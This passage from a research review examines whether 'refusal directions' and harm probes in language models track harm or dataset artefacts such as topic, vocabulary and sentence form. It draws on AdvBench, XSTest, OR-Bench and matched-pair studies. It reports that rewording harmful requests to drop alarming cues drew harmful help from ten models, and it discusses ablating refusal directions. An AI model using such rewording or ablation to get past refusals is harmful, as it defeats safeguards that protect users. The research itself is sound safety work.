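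When Golchin and Wetter reworded the requests to remove these cues but keep the intent, ten recent models that had refused most of the originals gave harmful help with most of the new versions. The rewording changed more than a few words, so this doesn't measure the effect of vocabulary alone, but it does suggest that alarming words are part of what makes models refuse. If so, a direction that partly tracks alarming words could represent refusal accurately but harm poorly. Golchin and Wetter also suspect that developers rely on similar cues in their own safety training and tests, because the rewording worked so widely and developers' own tests had also rated these models as reasonably safe.

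### What the collections leave out, and what they share

AdvBench's requests are deliberately plain, because researchers who test attacks add the disguise themselves and need an undisguised request to start from. The plain wording becomes a fault when a study uses the same requests to find out how a model represents harm in general. Each request is also a single message, so the dataset doesn't include attacks that unfold over several messages. Kramár and colleagues' sliding-window probe missed many attacks of that kind.

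The datasets contain few borderline requests. The ten models in Golchin and Wetter's study gave unsafe answers to an average of 3.9% of the 207 distinct AdvBench requests in their original wording, or about eight requests per model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave none. AdvBench therefore yields too few answered requests for a researcher to compare harmful requests that a model refused with ones it answered. HarmBench is slightly better, with unsafe answers to an average of about 21 of its 200 requests.

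*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) could help fill this gap. It contains 805 prompts in 115 sets, each built around one task. Each set has a benign prompt, a malicious one, a dual-use one (a request that could serve either purpose) and four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt. The prompts in a set are meant to be equally specific and complex, so that only the intent varies. One language model wrote the prompts and another checked their intent. The dataset excludes sets that still failed this check after revision. It is meant to test how models answer, but it would also suit a study of activations, because a harm signal should rise from the benign prompt to the malicious one while the topic stays the same.

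Some datasets share prompts, so a test on a second dataset may include prompts from the training data. For example, nearly half of JailbreakBench's harmful requests come from AdvBench, HarmBench or HarmBench's predecessor. Golchin and Wetter found that 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts came from AdvBench, and removed them before using the rest as an independent test.

Removing exact copies is easy, but the remaining prompts may still share topics and phrasing. Golchin and Wetter count more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench and their main derivatives. When two of these papers report similar findings about a refusal direction, both findings may be based on much the same few hundred requests.

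### Matching the harmless prompts

The obvious remedy is to compare each harmful request with a very similar harmless one. In the two-coordinate example, subtracting harmless instructions at (0, 1) from harmful instructions at (3, 1) gives (3, 0), which is nonzero only in the harm coordinate.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, collected 450 pairs of prompts with a shared topic and similar phrasing, one asking for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand. Schwarz then computed a difference in means from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of five models, and applied it unchanged to the pairs. Two of the models were community versions with altered refusal behaviour, but their results were similar to the others'.

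The table compares these directions with classifiers that count words or short runs of characters. The broad test used other AdvBench requests and XSTest's safe prompts, and the matched test used the main set of 70 pairs.

| Classifier | Training prompts | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means on activations | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
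| Text only | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Probes on activations | matched pairs | – | 0.980–0.995 |
| Text only | matched pairs | – | 0.954–0.955 |

Much of the original separation evidently came from topic and form, since it disappears when both prompts in a pair share them. But the directions still did clearly better on these pairs than word counts learned from AdvBench and Alpaca, which did barely better than guessing. The activations must therefore have carried information about harm that simple word counts missed.

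It would be hard to build a filter on what remains. The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but the scores also depended heavily on the topic. Suppose one pair scores 9 and 8 and another scores 5 and 4, with the harmful request first. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the 5 also flags the harmless 8. With thresholds set on AdvBench, the directions caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Other classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but missed between a third and four fifths of the harmful ones.

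Training on the matched pairs solved most of this, and the resulting probes still had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on two further sets of pairs. So the models' activations distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic, even though AdvBench and Alpaca lack the examples a classifier needs to learn the distinction.

But the text-only classifiers also did well after training on the pairs, and adding activations did not measurably improve them. The language models that wrote the pairs must have consistently phrased harmful and legitimate requests differently. Perfect matching is impossible anyway, because two requests with identical wording would have the same label unless something outside the text distinguished them.

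A broader collection of requests may provide much of the benefit of matched pairs. Schwarz also computed directions from a reference set of about 4,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and rescaled the activations so that directions in which all prompts vary a lot counted for less. Without training on any of the matched pairs, this method reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the main set. Both the data and the method changed, so the experiment doesn't show which helped more.

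Matching can also remove too much. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) reports that unmatched contrasts yielded a direction that controlled refusal in one small Qwen model, but topic-matched contrasts did not. Petrov argues that the matched vector, about a tenth as long as the unmatched one, is too short to have an effect. That explanation wouldn't apply to ablation as Arditi and colleagues define it, because they scale the direction to length one before removing it.

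Sampling error is another possible explanation. If averaging over a limited number of prompts adds an error of length 0.5 at right angles to the true difference, the estimated direction is off by about 6 degrees when the true difference has length 5 and by 45 degrees when it has length 0.5. A matched contrast might therefore need many more prompts than an unmatched one.

A third possibility is that sensitive topics push the model towards refusal even when a request is harmless. Matching prompts by topic would then remove part of the cause of refusal along with the confound. The high scores of Schwarz's harmless requests would fit this explanation, but they come from a classifier, not from the models' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found working directions with prompts that differ by one word, but replacing "bomb" with "garden" changes the topic as well as the harm, so their result doesn't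 settle the question. Petrov's evidence is thin because it comes from one model of an unusual design and ten harmful test prompts per setting.

### Testing with XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest controls for alarming vocabulary by using the same words in safe and unsafe prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models using all 450 prompts. To prevent a probe from memorising particular words, Tsatsos held out each type of safe prompt together with the unsafe prompts that share its vocabulary. The probes had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 on the held-out types, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728, showing that the activations contained more than the wording.

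The same probes scored lower on OR-Bench, between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. The advantage was only 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of Alpaca instructions, so a test on Alpaca alone would have hidden this high rate of false alarms. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

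The threshold didn't transfer either. It was set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Some of the disagreement may come from OR-Bench's labels, which are based on automatic moderation. Tsatsos warns against treating them as an independent truth about harm.

A good result on XSTest can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of its safe prompts, while Schwarz's directions, which came from AdvBench and Alpaca, flagged at most 1.2%. The two studies used different tokens, layers and methods for setting thresholds, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Sentence form could also explain it, because XSTest consists mostly of questions. If a direction is partly based on the instruction form of AdvBench's harmful prompts, it would give questions low scores whether or not they are harmful.

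Schwarz's controls fit this explanation. The text-only classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca flagged only 0.8% and 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but they did little better than guessing on the matched pairs. They flagged 66% to 80% of the harmless requests in those pairs, which were similar in form to the harmful ones. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned why killing a Python process is harmless.

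### Harmless tasks and four-way sorting

Smith and colleagues' harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a harmful request, also remove the harm but keep the alarming words. Because every alarming word appears in both versions, this method controls vocabulary much more closely than searching for similar prompts, and it takes almost no effort.

Each task has its own fixed wording, so a probe could learn to classify "How many words are in the following text" as harmless without learning anything about harm. Smith and colleagues guarded against this by testing the probe on two tasks left out of its training, but two is a small sample. Wrapping a request in several tasks and jailbreaks also adds examples without adding different requests, so any duplication or narrow coverage in the original collection remains.

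None of these remedies separates harm from refusal. For that, researchers have to sort prompts by what the model actually did as well as by whether they are harmful. Let HR and HA be the average activations on harmful requests that the model refused and answered, and BR and BA the averages on benign requests that it refused and answered. The two effects are then:

harm difference = ½[(HR − BR) + (HA − BA)]

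refusal difference = ½[(HR − HA) + (BR − BA)]

The difference between refused harmful requests (HR) and answered harmless ones (BA) is the sum of a harm difference and a refusal difference. Suppose the average activations are (3, 3) for HR, (0, 0) for BA and (3, 1) for answered harmful requests (HA). The harm difference, HA − BA, is (3, 1), and the refusal difference, HR − HA, is (0, 2). A study that uses only HR and BA can calculate the sum, (3, 3), but can't separate it into the two differences.

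Joad and colleagues chose their sparse features from these two groups. They suggest that reading activations earlier in the prompt would help separate features that respond to the request from those that prepare the answer.

Even with all four groups, the source of the prompts can be a confound. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the rarer groups came largely from separate collections. With this design, subtracting HA from HR also subtracts one collection's style from another's. It would be better to draw all four groups from one collection with many borderline prompts, then check that a text-only classifier can't distinguish the groups. Different models refuse different prompts, so researchers have to repeat the sorting for every model, and the rarest group limits the sample size.

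### Do working interventions make up for bad data?

One reply to these criticisms is that the directions Arditi and colleagues found changed refusal on new prompts, which a vector for question marks presumably wouldn't do. Random vectors in related experiments had much smaller effects. Arditi and colleagues' rule for choosing between candidates should also have excluded some vectors dominated by general features of language.

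A vector that makes a model refuse to list the benefits of yoga has a real effect on refusal, even if the differences between AdvBench and Alpaca are accidental. Researchers can also use interventions to remove false candidates from a list of sparse features. If amplifying and suppressing a question-mark feature never changes refusal, they can drop it, even if it separates the datasets almost perfectly.

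But a direction can control refusal even if it represents more than harm. Take the mixed direction (0.6, 0.8) from the two-coordinate example, and suppose the model refuses whenever the harm coordinate exceeds 2. A harmful instruction at (3, 1) scores 2.6 along the direction, so ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The harm coordinate is now below 2, and the model answers. Adding the full difference of (3, 4) to a harmless question at (0, −3) gives (3, 1), and the model refuses. The direction passes both tests although sentence form accounts for 64% of its squared length (0.8² = 0.64). In a space with thousands of coordinates, it would also do better on these tests than nearly any random vector, because a random vector would hardly overlap with harm.

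Joad and colleagues found that steering with directions from either incomplete questions or harmful requests made Gemma refuse nearly everything, so a successful steering test is weak evidence of the kind of prompts a direction came from. Ablation is more selective, but its result can depend heavily on which prompts are in the sample. Joad and colleagues also note that their ablation tests on safety prompts used only requests the model had already refused, so some fall in refusal was to be expected.

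Interventions therefore can't establish what a direction represents or how much of it the model uses. They also can't show that a detector built on the direction is reliable. The detector flags a request based on where its activation lies along the whole direction, including the part related to sentence form. In the example, that part was enough to rank a harmless instruction above a harmful question.

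Testing new prompts from the same collections doesn't help much either, because the training and test prompts share the same cues. In the example, ablation also changes the value for sentence form from 1 to −1.08. If a model's refusals depended partly on sentence form, researchers would attribute to harm alone an effect that came from both harm and sentence form.

A better control would steer with the suspected confound, such as sentence form, by itself. Researchers could compute a form vector by subtracting the average activation on harmless questions from the average on harmless instructions. They could scale it to the same length as the refusal direction and add it to the model's activations on new prompts. They could then remove the form vector's component from the refusal direction and test what is left. If the form vector had no effect and the remaining direction still worked, sentence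 form would be an unlikely explanation for the original result. The same test would work for topic, using harmless prompts about hacking or drugs and harmless prompts about cooking.
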